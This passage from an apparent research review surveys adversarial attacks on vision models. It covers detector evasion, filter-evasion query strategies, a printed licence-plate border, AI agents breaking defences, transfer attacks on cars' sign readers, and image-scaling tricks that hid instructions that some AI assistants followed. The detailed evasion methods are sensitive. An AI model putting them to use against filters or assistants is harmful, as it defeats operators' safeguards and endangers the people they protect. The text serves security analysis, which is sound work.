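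One group of generated-image detectors developed since 2020 runs a picture backwards through an image generator, or part of one, rebuilds it, and measures how much the copy differs from the original. A generated picture usually changes less in this process than a photograph does. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on three of these detectors: DIRE, which compares the pixels of the two pictures; LaRE², which compares compressed versions; and AEROBLADE, which uses only the generator's compression step and needs no training.

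They tested each program with four generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each of the twelve combinations. An attacker with full access could change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% in every combination, so the programs labelled almost every real image as generated and almost every generated image as real. When the limit was reduced to one level, as in Carlini and Farid's attack, AEROBLADE's accuracy still fell to about 20%.

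Jiang and colleagues then computed the changes on one detector and tested them on another that used a different method and was trained on images from a different generator. Average accuracy for the six pairings was between 49% and 52%, which they describe as a collapse to random guessing. Random noise of the same maximum size did much less harm, leaving DIRE at about 85% accuracy and LaRE² at about 75% on FLUX images.

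An accuracy of 50% can mislead here, because half the test pictures were real and the target put nearly all the pictures in the same class instead of classifying each one at random. Whether this helps a forger depends on the class. Jiang and colleagues gave the detectors pure noise to test how they classify uninterpretable pictures. AEROBLADE classified all of it as real, while DIRE trained on one of the generators classified all of it as fake. If the detectors treat attacked pictures in the same way, the attack gets every forgery past AEROBLADE, but that version of DIRE rejects every picture, whether forged or honest, which would embarrass the operator without helping the forger. The attacker without access apparently couldn't choose the direction of the error, as the full-access attacker could.

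The usual defenses helped little. One of them, purification, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generator to try to remove the attack. Accuracy stayed near 50% in most settings. Purification also reduced accuracy on unattacked images, to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE, because it erased the small differences that the detectors measure.

Adversarial training, which AEROBLADE can't use because it has no training, gave mixed results. DIRE's accuracy under attack remained at 0% for three generators and reached 3.4% for the fourth. LaRE² reached between 23% and 39% on three generators and 90.3% on FLUX, where it also kept 98.1% on unaltered pictures. Jiang and colleagues explain the difference by comparing how far an attack moves the measured quantity with the size of that quantity:

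ρ = ‖φ(x_adv) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

Here φ(x) is the reconstruction difference for picture x, and x_adv is the attacked picture. For DIRE, ρ was about 0.9, so the disturbance was nearly as large as the signal. For LaRE², ρ was lower. This explanation is plausible, but the training method may also be part of the cause. To save computation, Jiang and colleagues trained DIRE against changes to the reconstruction difference, whereas the attacker changed the picture.

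### What it costs to be caught asking

In both attacks without weights, the attacker computed the changes without querying the target. An attacker who does query it can do better than a blind transfer, but has to submit many pictures of the kind the target is meant to catch. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers have measured this burden wrongly. Most papers count queries, and researchers have reduced the number from over 100,000 per picture to a few hundred or a few thousand. But an attacker can lose a social network account by uploading a picture that the filter flags as obscene, whereas uploading a holiday photograph carries almost no risk.

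They write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the ordinary cost of a query and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flag. They tested existing attacks on an image classifier, treating the picture's original class as the forbidden one, and in every case half or more of the queries came back flagged. RayS, the most economical attack, needed a median of 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged.

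These attacks search for the point between a forbidden picture and an altered one at which the filter's decision changes, and the attacker sees only that decision. The quickest method is to keep halving the interval. With 1,000 possible positions, this takes about ten queries, but about five of them fall on the forbidden side and are flagged. Moving one position at a time from the permitted side can take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when you have only one egg, with a broken egg standing for a flagged query. With two eggs, a coarse search followed by a fine one takes at most about 63 drops.

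They modified RayS along these lines and tried it on a commercial filter for sexual images, using 200 pictures. For changes of the same size, the original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, and the modified one needed 311, 79 of which were flagged. The changes were visible but left the content recognisable. If flags cost nothing extra, the modified attack is more expensive. It makes 86 more queries to avoid 93 flags, so it becomes cheaper once a flag costs about as much as a query. If a flag costs 1,000 times as much as a query, the modified attack costs less than half as much as the original.

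The filter that Debenedetti and colleagues tested did not penalize users for flagged pictures, since its customers pay to have such pictures checked. To estimate how many accounts an attack would use up on a real platform, they applied Meta's published rules, under which an account loses the right to post for a day after seven violations. At seven flags per account, the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the modified one 12. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the idea with attacks that adjust their mix of queries to the penalty for a flag. Eykholt and colleagues are more skeptical, because even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

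Someone who holds the filter's weights can avoid these flags by running the search on their own copy. Debenedetti and colleagues note that training a substitute on the filter's outputs doesn't avoid them, because the attacker needs examples of flagged pictures to train it.

### A printed border against a licence-plate reader

Most of the figures so far come from altered files. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) measured a printed attack outdoors on a small budget. They targeted fast-alpr, open-source software that finds a number plate with a YOLO-family detector and reads the characters with a second network. Their attack, SPAR, is a printed border that sits around the plate without covering any of it. They argue from Texas law and past court decisions that such a border is legal there.

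The researchers computed one border to make the software misread or miss the plate, and another to make it report a particular wrong number. They had the weights of both networks and 300 photographs of one car, which one person labelled within several hours. The attack cost less than $100, about half of it for a print shop. The commercial AI systems ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet wrote all the code from general instructions and suggested the paper's two main technical ideas. One was the total variation term that Thys and colleagues had used in 2019. The other was to fit the border to the plate's angle in each training photograph, which does a similar job to the random rotations that Thys and colleagues used.

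For the main test, Kalidasu and Ganapathy photographed the car from a grid of positions up to 50 feet away, in four kinds of light. Their headline figure is a 60% drop in accuracy, meaning that the first border reduced the number of correct readings in full sunlight by 60% compared with no border. Over all the conditions, the drop was 49.2%. The second border made the software report the chosen number in 17.8% of the photographs taken at dusk and in 13.8% overall. The chosen number differed from the real one in only two characters, which made this much easier than passing for an arbitrary car.

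The border failed when a camera flash lit the plate at night. The plate reflected the light strongly and the printed border did not, so the plate stood out. The number of correct readings rose by 35%, probably because the border helped the software find the plate. Many plate cameras work at night, and some use infrared light, which Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not test.

The main test was harder for the attacker in one respect, because Kalidasu and Ganapathy computed the borders using one detector and tested them on a larger version of it. They switched to the larger version for the grid of photographs because the original often missed distant plates even when there was no border. The borders still worked against the larger version.

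Unlike Thys and colleagues, they did not test a border of random noise for comparison, so some of the drop could be the effect of any busy pattern around a plate. Their own results give this some support. When they pasted the border into photographs digitally, correct readings fell by 72.5%. A border computed without the smoothness term allowed 98.7% more correct readings than the full version, which is still about 45% fewer than with no border. The careful design clearly mattered, but the cruder border produced more than half of the full version's drop.

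Kalidasu and Ganapathy didn't try the border on other cars, plates or software, and they don't claim it would work on them. To avoid enabling harm, they chose not to test commercial readers or release their code. They also didn't measure how much the AI systems helped, which would require comparing people with and without that help. The experimenters were university researchers who could recognise a good suggestion. Their result shows that someone with the weights no longer has to write the code for an attack like this.

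### How much expertise AI agents replace

An ordinary published detector is not built to resist attack, and its gradient is easy to obtain. Breaking a defended model takes more skill. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents have that skill. An agent received the code of a defended image classifier and 1,000 pictures, and had to write a program that altered the pictures within a set limit. The agent succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its original level.

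The benchmark has 51 defences taken from research code and 24 rewritten as teaching exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences (the paper also gives 17% in one place). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real defences, 11 of the 51, but fewer of the exercises, 13 of the 24. An attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. Both Claude models worked inside an agent that Carlini and colleagues built for the task, and general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences.

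The exercises and the real defences use similar ideas, and the main difference is how readable the code is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form. It obtained a usable gradient for 22 of them and completed the attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions missing from that version. People struggle with such code too. Carlini and colleagues started from 211 papers with public code, and most of the programs still would not run after a few hours of manual work.

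Publishing code therefore helps an attacker less than one might expect if the code is old and poorly documented. Popular detectors, by contrast, have developers who work hard to make them easy to install and run. This ease of use attracts honest users, but it also removes the obstacles that took most of the agents' effort.

The benchmark may overstate the agents' ability, because other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, and the models may have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since giving an agent the attack paper directly didn't noticeably help. However, the scores date from March 2025, and language models have become much better programmers since then, so the scores are a lower bound on what an agent can do now. The licence-plate experiment used newer models and an undefended target, which is closer to what an attacker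 would face with an ordinary published detector.

### What documentation gives without the weights

An image-scaling attack needs neither the model's weights nor its gradients, because it exploits the step that shrinks a picture before the model receives it. If software reduces a picture from 2,560 × 2,560 pixels to 640 × 640 by the simplest method, it keeps one pixel in sixteen and discards the rest. A person looking at the full picture sees mostly the discarded pixels, so an attacker can choose the kept pixels to show the model something quite different.

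In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao and colleagues described the attack and used it to give image classifiers a different picture from the one a person sees. In 2025 the security company Trail of Bits applied it to AI assistants that accept pictures. Its researchers hid written instructions in pictures that became legible only after the assistant's software shrank the picture, and some assistants followed them.

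To place the hidden picture, the attacker must know the reduced image's size and the reduction method. Different methods blend neighbouring pixels differently, so a picture prepared for one may come out of another as a blur. Both details are in the documentation or code of a published model. An attacker may be able to work them out for a closed service by submitting test pictures, as Trail of Bits did, so keeping them secret gives the operator some time and a chance to notice the tests.

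Changing the model's weights doesn't stop this attack, because the model correctly reads the picture it receives. The operator has to change the resizing step, for instance to a method that averages all the pixels, or show the user the reduced picture. The attack also requires control over the exact pixels of a file, so it threatens services that accept uploads but is of little use to someone walking past a camera, who can't choose which pixels the software will keep.

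## Experiments in which the attacker holds only a similar public model

An attacker who can't get the weights of a camera's detector can instead try a transfer attack, which uses a pattern computed on a public detector to fool the camera's detector. In laboratory tests, such attacks have eliminated nearly all of the accuracy of some detectors and barely affected others. The outcome depends on how the attacker computes the pattern and on what the two models have in common.

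### One poster and two detectors

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) tried to keep a detector from recognizing a stop sign. They had the weights of YOLOv2 and computed a pattern that lowered the highest "stop sign" score in the image. Their early patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the frame, so they had the program place and rotate the sign at random while computing the pattern. They printed the result as a full-size poster that covers the sign and as a pair of rectangular stickers for its top and bottom.

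The researchers filmed the altered sign, starting 30 feet away and continuing until it left the view, and ran the videos through YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. They had not used Faster R-CNN to compute the pattern. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Pattern and place | YOLOv2 (used to compute the pattern) | Faster R-CNN (not used) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
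| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

Indoors, the poster worked as well on Faster R-CNN as on YOLOv2. Outdoors, its success rate on Faster R-CNN was just over half its rate on YOLOv2, and the stickers did even worse.

These figures probably overstate how well the attack transfers. YOLOv2 reported any sign that scored at least 0.1, while Faster R-CNN had a threshold of 0.8, so a sign that scored 0.5 on both would count as found by YOLOv2 and missed by Faster R-CNN. Eykholt and colleagues also give no miss rate for an unaltered sign. A detector with a threshold that high may well miss an ordinary sign in some frames, especially when the sign is far away or half out of view.

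"Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors" assumes that a real system would act on what it detects in the majority of frames. By that rule, the poster would fool YOLOv2 outdoors but not Faster R-CNN, which still detected the sign in about 60% of the frames.

### Why two models make the same mistake

A detector learns to find stop signs from whatever distinguishes them in its training photographs, including colour, shape and fine textures that people don't notice. Two detectors trained on similar photographs will rely on some of the same cues even if their architectures differ, so a pattern that disrupts a shared cue impairs both.

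Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, express this in terms of gradients. Suppose an attacker changes an image by a small distance ε, in the direction in which the surrogate's loss rises fastest. The target's loss then rises by roughly

ε × S × R

S is the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small changes in the image. R is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. R is 1 if the attacker holds the target itself, because the two gradients are then identical, and 0 if the gradients are at right angles, in which case the change has no effect on the target. At 60 degrees R is 0.5, so the attacker gets half the effect of full access and would need a change twice as large to match it, if the approximation still held.

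Even a small R helps the attacker because images contain so many numbers. A 640 × 640 colour image has more than a million, so two random directions of change are almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine of around 0.001. A surrogate with an R of 0.1 gives the attacker a tenth of the effect of full access, which is about a hundred times the effect of random noise of the same size.

Demontis and colleagues also consider how much the surrogate's loss would change if someone retrained it on a different sample of the same kind of data. When the loss changes a lot, an attack tends to exploit quirks of one training run, which the target is unlikely to share. Simpler surrogates vary less, so attacks built on them usually work better against the target. The target's sensitivity, S, matters whichever surrogate the attacker chooses, and the target's owner can reduce it through training.

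They tested these ideas on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. For the digits, they trained the surrogate and the target to tell an 8 from a 9, using separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker never queried the target. Attacks still transferred, so two models can have the same weaknesses without sharing any training images. However, these were small classifiers, and the formula assumes that the loss changes linearly over the whole alteration to the input. That is reasonable for faint changes to pixels but not for a poster over a stop sign. The formula is more useful for explaining why one surrogate beats another than for predicting how often a printed pattern will work.

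The size of the change also matters. Carlini and Farid stopped at the smallest change that fooled the surrogate, while Demontis and colleagues changed each image as much as the limit allowed.

### Transfer between families of detectors

Researchers have usually tested transfer with their own choice of detectors, pictures and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) ran four published attacks on seven detectors under the same conditions. All the detectors were trained on COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The main measure was mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds objects, names them correctly and doesn't report things that aren't there.

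OSFD, the most effective attack, distorts the features that the surrogate's backbone extracts, whereas many attacks target the final boxes and classes. EBAD uses several surrogates together to try to make detectors misclassify objects. The table gives the percentage of its original mAP that each detector lost.

| Detector | Backbone | OSFD computed on YOLOv3 | OSFD computed on Mask R-CNN | EBAD computed on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN |
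|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 91.3% (full access) | 67.3% | 74.5% (full access) |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 90.7% | 89.8% | 72.5% (full access) |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 88.7% | 39.0% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 89.5% | 89.8% | 53.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 85.5% | 99.4% (full access) | 17.1% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 84.3% | 76.1% | 12.1% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 27.3% | 40.2% | 4.5% |

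With OSFD, an attacker who held only YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, could do almost as much damage to five other detectors as to YOLOv3 itself, so knowing which of these detectors the target ran would have helped very little. With EBAD, older detectors such as YOLOv3 were poor surrogates for newer ones. A vendor that tested its product only against EBAD might wrongly conclude that its private detector was safe from transfer attacks.

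Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors, but in their results only DINO held up well. DETR, which uses a transformer to predict its boxes, lost 89.5% of its mAP to the attack crafted on YOLOv3. Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone, lost 85.5%. Unlike the others, DINO uses transformers throughout, has a larger version of Mask R-CNN's backbone and was the most accurate detector before the attack. The benchmark can't show which of these differences protected it.

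DINO performed worst against the attack computed on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is the most similar to DINO's. Its mAP fell from 89.6 to about 54. The same method computed on Faster R-CNN reduced DINO's mAP by only 15.4%. This is some evidence that a shared type of backbone matters, as Liang and colleagues suggested.

On these results, an attacker who already has YOLOv3 and OSFD would gain little from FCOS's weights. DINO's weights could help much more, because the older detectors are poor substitutes for it. Winter and colleagues didn't compute the attack on DINO's own weights, so how much more is unknown, although Mask R-CNN lost nearly all its accuracy when they attacked it that way.

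Some attacks transfer poorly even between implementations of the same model. TOG, an older method, reduced mAP from 78.72 to 1.88 on the YOLOv3 implementation it was computed on, but only from 75.84 to 59.47 on another. An attacker who correctly guessed that the target was YOLOv3 but downloaded the wrong implementation would have lost most of the effect. Winter and colleagues explain that the designers of early attacks mainly wanted to succeed with full access to the model and paid little attention to transfer.

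An attacker who has the model's exact weights may still fail if the image is resized before it reaches the model. AFOG, an attack designed for transformer detectors, reduced DETR's mAP to 13.23 with full access. The attack had resized each picture before altering it, and when the researchers returned the altered pictures to their original size, DETR's mAP was 66.56. A product's preprocessing can spoil a fragile attack in this way even if nobody intended it as a defence.

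OSFD makes detectors report many false objects, which lowers mAP even when the detector still finds the real ones, so a large fall in mAP doesn't necessarily mean that objects were hidden. Winter and colleagues also measured the share of real objects that each detector found and named correctly. For DETR, the attack from YOLOv3 reduced this share from 91.9% to about 31%, so the detector missed or misnamed most objects. For DINO, the share fell from 96.9% to about 79% under the worst attack, so someone trying to pass a DINO camera unseen would usually have failed.

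All the attacks in the benchmark also alter a whole image file. The benchmark left out printed patterns because researchers can't standardise the lighting, angle and printing. OSFD took an average of 44 seconds per image on one graphics card.

### Products built on the same public model

A company that fine-tunes a public model starts with weights that an attacker can also download. Experiments can test how much of the public model's weakness remains after fine-tuning, but surveys of deployed software are needed to find out how many companies fine-tune public models.

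Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, studied models built on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP's vision encoder divides a picture into small patches and gives each one a list of numbers, its features, at every layer. Other developers use these features to build detectors, captioning systems and other products. Attacking such a system would normally require a loss suited to its task, such as a detector's score for "person". Hu and colleagues avoided this by attacking the features directly.

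Their program first runs the original picture through the public encoder and records the features. It then alters the picture and compares the new features with the old ones by their cosine, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The quantity to minimise is

L = Σ cos(f, f′)

where f is a patch's original list, f′ is its altered list, and the sum runs over every patch and layer. Each step uses the encoder's gradient to turn the lists further from their original directions, while keeping every colour value within 8 levels out of 255 of the original. After 250 steps, the picture looks almost unchanged to a person, but its features describe something else. The attacker needs no labelled pictures, no queries and no knowledge of what the product does.

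Hu and colleagues tried the altered pictures on about 20 models that use CLIP, covering four tasks:

- **Labelling every pixel.** The score of one model, SAN, fell from 54.1 to 6.1 out of 100.
- **Detecting objects.** Six detectors kept on average 29% of their original score under the best attack, and 14% for kinds of object that were missing from their training data.
- **Writing captions.** On a standard measure of caption quality, LLaVA, an open model that discusses pictures, fell from 106.9 to 57.0.
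- **Answering questions about a picture.** The two models tested kept 67% of their accuracy on average. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models partly guess the answer from the wording of the question.

The choice of attack mattered as much here as in the detector benchmark, and a weak method gained little from the shared ancestor. On Detic, one of the six detectors, the new attack reduced average precision from 51.1 to 20.1. An older feature attack, computed on the same encoder with the same limit on the change, reduced it only to 47.5.

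The products that Hu and colleagues describe as inheriting weaknesses from a parent model seem to share those weaknesses even without the parent's exact weights. The researchers computed attacks on two CLIP encoders with different architectures, ViT-B and ConvNeXt-L. Five of the six detectors use a ViT-B encoder and none uses ConvNeXt-L, yet the ConvNeXt-L attack did more damage to all six. Attacks computed on encoders with the same architecture but trained to classify images transferred much less well. The researchers attribute the shared weaknesses to CLIP's training, which matches pictures to text.

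An attacker may not need to identify the exact public model a product was built on, as long as they choose one of the right kind. Withholding one CLIP encoder would do little to protect products that use it while similar encoders remain public. The choice of model still matters sometimes. The ViT-B attack reduced LLaVA's question-answering accuracy from 54.1% to 37.6%, but the ConvNeXt-L attack reduced it only to 50.2%. An attacker who can query a product could compute a set of pictures from each likely model and keep whichever set works best, at the risk of someone noticing the failed attempts.

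Fine-tuning makes the attack harder because it moves the product's weights away from the public ones. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) studies this case for Segment Anything, Meta's model for tracing outlines, and assumes that the attacker knows neither the product's task nor its training data. The paper shows mathematically that an attack that simply pushes the public model's features as far as possible from the originals goes in a somewhat wrong direction, because the fine-tuned model has a different gradient (R is below 1, in the terms of Demontis and colleagues). It proposes starting from a pattern that captures the public model's general weaknesses and then adapting that pattern to each picture.

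*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) is more doubtful about attacks on Segment Anything's encoder. It describes their transfer to downstream models as "barely verified" and argues that a large gap between the two models' data greatly hinders an attack. The paper presents its own attack as better, which gives it a reason to criticize earlier ones, but the objection is sensible, because a model fine-tuned on X-rays has much less in common with a model trained on everyday photographs than one fine-tuned on street scenes does.

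*Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) computed attacks on one version of the original Segment Anything and tested them on several smaller or modified versions. Most of these traced outlines less accurately as the attack grew stronger, but MobileSAM, a version for phones, resisted better. An online service also seemed more robust, though the test used only a few hand-picked images.

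In their benchmark, Winter and colleagues lightly fine-tuned the YOLOv3 detector on ordinary photographs from VOC2007, another public collection, as a comparison for their defended models. They appear to have reused attack pictures computed on the original YOLOv3, which is what an attacker with only the public weights would have. Under the weaker setting of EBAD, the original model had an mAP of 22.0 and the fine-tuned one 48.7. Under OSFD, the original had 6.6 and the fine-tuned one 8.3. Fine-tuning gave useful protection against EBAD but almost none against OSFD, so it isn't a dependable defence. Both collections show everyday objects, however, and retraining for a very different job might change the model more.

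### Robust models as surrogates

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool, also makes image classifiers more useful to an attacker. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions of the same designs.

For the main test, they computed attacks on four small architectures and tried the altered pictures on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The test used 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 classes, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 16 levels out of 255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy. Its first row averages the figures that Awad and colleagues list for each target on unaltered pictures.

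| Pictures | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Altered using ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Altered using adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training protected the targets fairly well against attacks from ordinary surrogates. Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates removed that protection and left the defended targets less accurate than the undefended ones. Against ordinary targets, adversarially trained surrogates had an advantage of only about six points over ordinary ones.

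Awad and colleagues explain this by the image features each model relies on. They mapped the pixels that most influenced each model's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained model relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary model relied more on the texture of the feathers and on patches of background. Many models need to recognise heads and legs, so an attack that disrupts those parts should affect many of them. This fits the account by Demontis and colleagues, in which training can make a target less sensitive to change while bringing its gradient closer to those of other robust models. However, the maps cover only a few examples and don't prove the explanation.

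There were exceptions within families. An attack computed on the ordinary DenseNet121 left the ordinary DenseNet201 with 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for an attack computed on the adversarially trained version. For two EfficientNet models, the figures were 14.4% and 22.9%. An attacker who knows that a product runs an ordinary model from a particular family may therefore do better with an ordinary surrogate from the same family. A robust surrogate is more useful when the attacker doesn't know the family or expects a defended target.

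The attack also allowed changes of up to 16 levels, whereas the defended models had been trained only against changes of up to 2. An attacker with full access could reduce the eight defended targets to between 6% and 13% accuracy with a change of just 5 levels. The experiment shows which surrogates transfer better when large changes are allowed, but it doesn't show that adversarial training fails against the small changes it was meant to resist.

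Publishing a robust model mainly endangers other robust models. Suppose a vendor has adversarially trained its private classifier, and attackers have only ordinary public models. On these averages, a transfer attack would reduce the classifier's accuracy to 48%. If someone then published a robust model trained in a similar way, attackers could use it to reduce that accuracy to 13%, even with the vendor's weights still secret. The same release would pose much less risk to a vendor with an ordinary classifier.

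Publication also helps vendors who can't afford adversarial training. Winter and colleagues cite work that made a detector much more robust by starting from an adversarially trained backbone. If many vendors started from the same public backbone, their products would better resist attacks built on ordinary models, but an attacker could download that backbone and use it as a surrogate for all of them. Vendors would have to weigh better protection from common attacks against the chance that one attack works on all their products.

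Withholding one more robust classifier would probably achieve little now, because Awad and colleagues have released all their models and training code. The case for caution is stronger for robust detectors, which may have fewer substitutes, but neither Awad and colleagues nor Winter and colleagues tested them as surrogates. Awad and colleagues propose that anyone evaluating a robust model also measure how well attacks computed on it transfer to other models. A developer could do this before deciding whether to release the weights.

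Vendors that buy or build a defended detector could use the same test. Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on pictures altered by OSFD. The training raised its mAP on OSFD pictures computed on Faster R-CNN from 22.4 to 69.8 and lowered its mAP on ordinary pictures from 75.8 to 73.5. However, that Faster R-CNN had not been adversarially trained. If detectors behave like the classifiers that Awad and colleagues tested, an adversarially trained one would have been a considerably better surrogate.

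## Tests on commercial products and services

In a laboratory test, the researcher counts the errors in a detector's output for each frame. A commercial product processes that output further before anyone sees it, and the maker usually keeps the model private. Researchers have tried patterns computed on public models against cars and online services, and the results have varied widely.

### Published attacks on four cars

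Many new cars read road signs with a camera behind the windscreen and show the speed limit or a stop sign on the dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether attacks from published research could hide signs from these systems. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not say which four models they tested, but listed five possible ones, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry.

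Wang and colleagues chose three sign-hiding attacks that had already shown some transfer with printed signs. RP2, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, had hidden a stop sign from Faster R-CNN in 18.9% of outdoor frames. The reported transfer rates for the other two, SIB and FTE, were 46.1% and 89.8%. None of the three research groups had published code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. With full access to the target model, the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals, or better in the case of SIB.

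The team computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They used weights that anyone can download for stop signs and trained the models themselves for 25 mph speed limit signs. One car recognizes only stop signs, two recognize only speed limit signs and one recognizes both, so there were five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two surrogates, this gave 30 combinations. The team drove towards each altered sign three times.

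The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, with the cars moving at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign and on passing a speed limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 had no effect in any run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE, which had the best published results and had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, failed in every run.

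Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car. RP2 worked when the researchers computed it on Faster R-CNN but not on YOLOv5, while SIB worked on YOLOv5 but not on Faster R-CNN. An attacker could therefore defeat a closed product using downloaded weights, but only with the right pairing of attack and surrogate model, which nobody could have predicted from the papers.

The 6.67% rate is the chance of success for someone who picks a combination at random. A patient attacker can do better by renting the same model of car and testing patterns on it in private. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car for all their runs. Under the cost model above, these trials are cheap, and nobody notices the failures. The attacker needs only one pattern that works, which the tests found for one of the five pairs of car and sign.

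With only three runs per combination, a score of zero doesn't prove that a pattern is useless. An attack that works 40% of the time would fail all three runs in about 22% of cases. But if most of the 28 failed combinations were that effective, it would be very unlikely for all 84 runs to fail.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. They seem too confident, because the figure includes all the cars sold by five brands. The team tested one model each from only four of those brands, and a brand may use different cameras in different models.

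### Why a brief detection can defeat a hiding attack

Something outside the detector may partly explain the low success rate. Wang and colleagues showed each car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. The researchers call this spatial memorisation, meaning that the system stores the sign and its position until the car has passed it, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

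With such a system, hiding a sign and faking one are very different tasks. Divide the approach into n detection moments, each just long enough for the system to register a sign. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to fool the detector at every moment, because a single correct detection goes into memory. To fake a sign, the attacker needs only one false detection. If the attack works at each moment with probability p, independently of the others, then

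chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of working at all ten. A faking attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of working at least once.

| Chance of fooling the detector at each moment | Hiding, 5 moments | Hiding, 10 moments | Faking, 5 moments | Faking, 10 moments |
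|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 41% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of moments depends on how long the sign is in view:

n = d / (v × t)

where d is the distance at which the system can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to register a sign. The cars in the experiment could do this within one second. If d is 50 metres and t is one second, a car travelling at 5 mph has about 22 chances to register the sign, while one at 30 mph has about four. With p at 0.9, the hiding attack succeeds 10% of the time at the lower speed and 66% at the higher one. The slow driving on the roof therefore probably made hiding harder than it would be on a road, although a faster car also gives the camera a less steady view.

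Detections at different moments aren't independent. A pattern often works at long range and fails close up, where the camera can see the sign clearly. Wang and colleagues account for this by giving each stretch of road its own probability of attack success and multiplying the probabilities. If an attack always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half, its average success rate is 50%, but a system that remembers detected signs will still register the sign every time.

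They applied this calculation to outdoor footage of printed stop signs, which they ran through public detectors. The usual measure is the average share of frames in which the attack works. The table compares it with the estimated chance that the attack hides the sign for the whole approach. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors.

| Attack | Full access, average of frames | Full access, whole approach | Transfer, average of frames | Transfer, whole approach |
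|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

With full access to the model, RP2 worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. That weak range means that even an attacker with the exact weights would have failed most of the time. RP2 and FTE unexpectedly have lower estimates with full access than in transfer. The full-access and transfer tests used different targets, so the table doesn't show how much having the weights helps an attacker.

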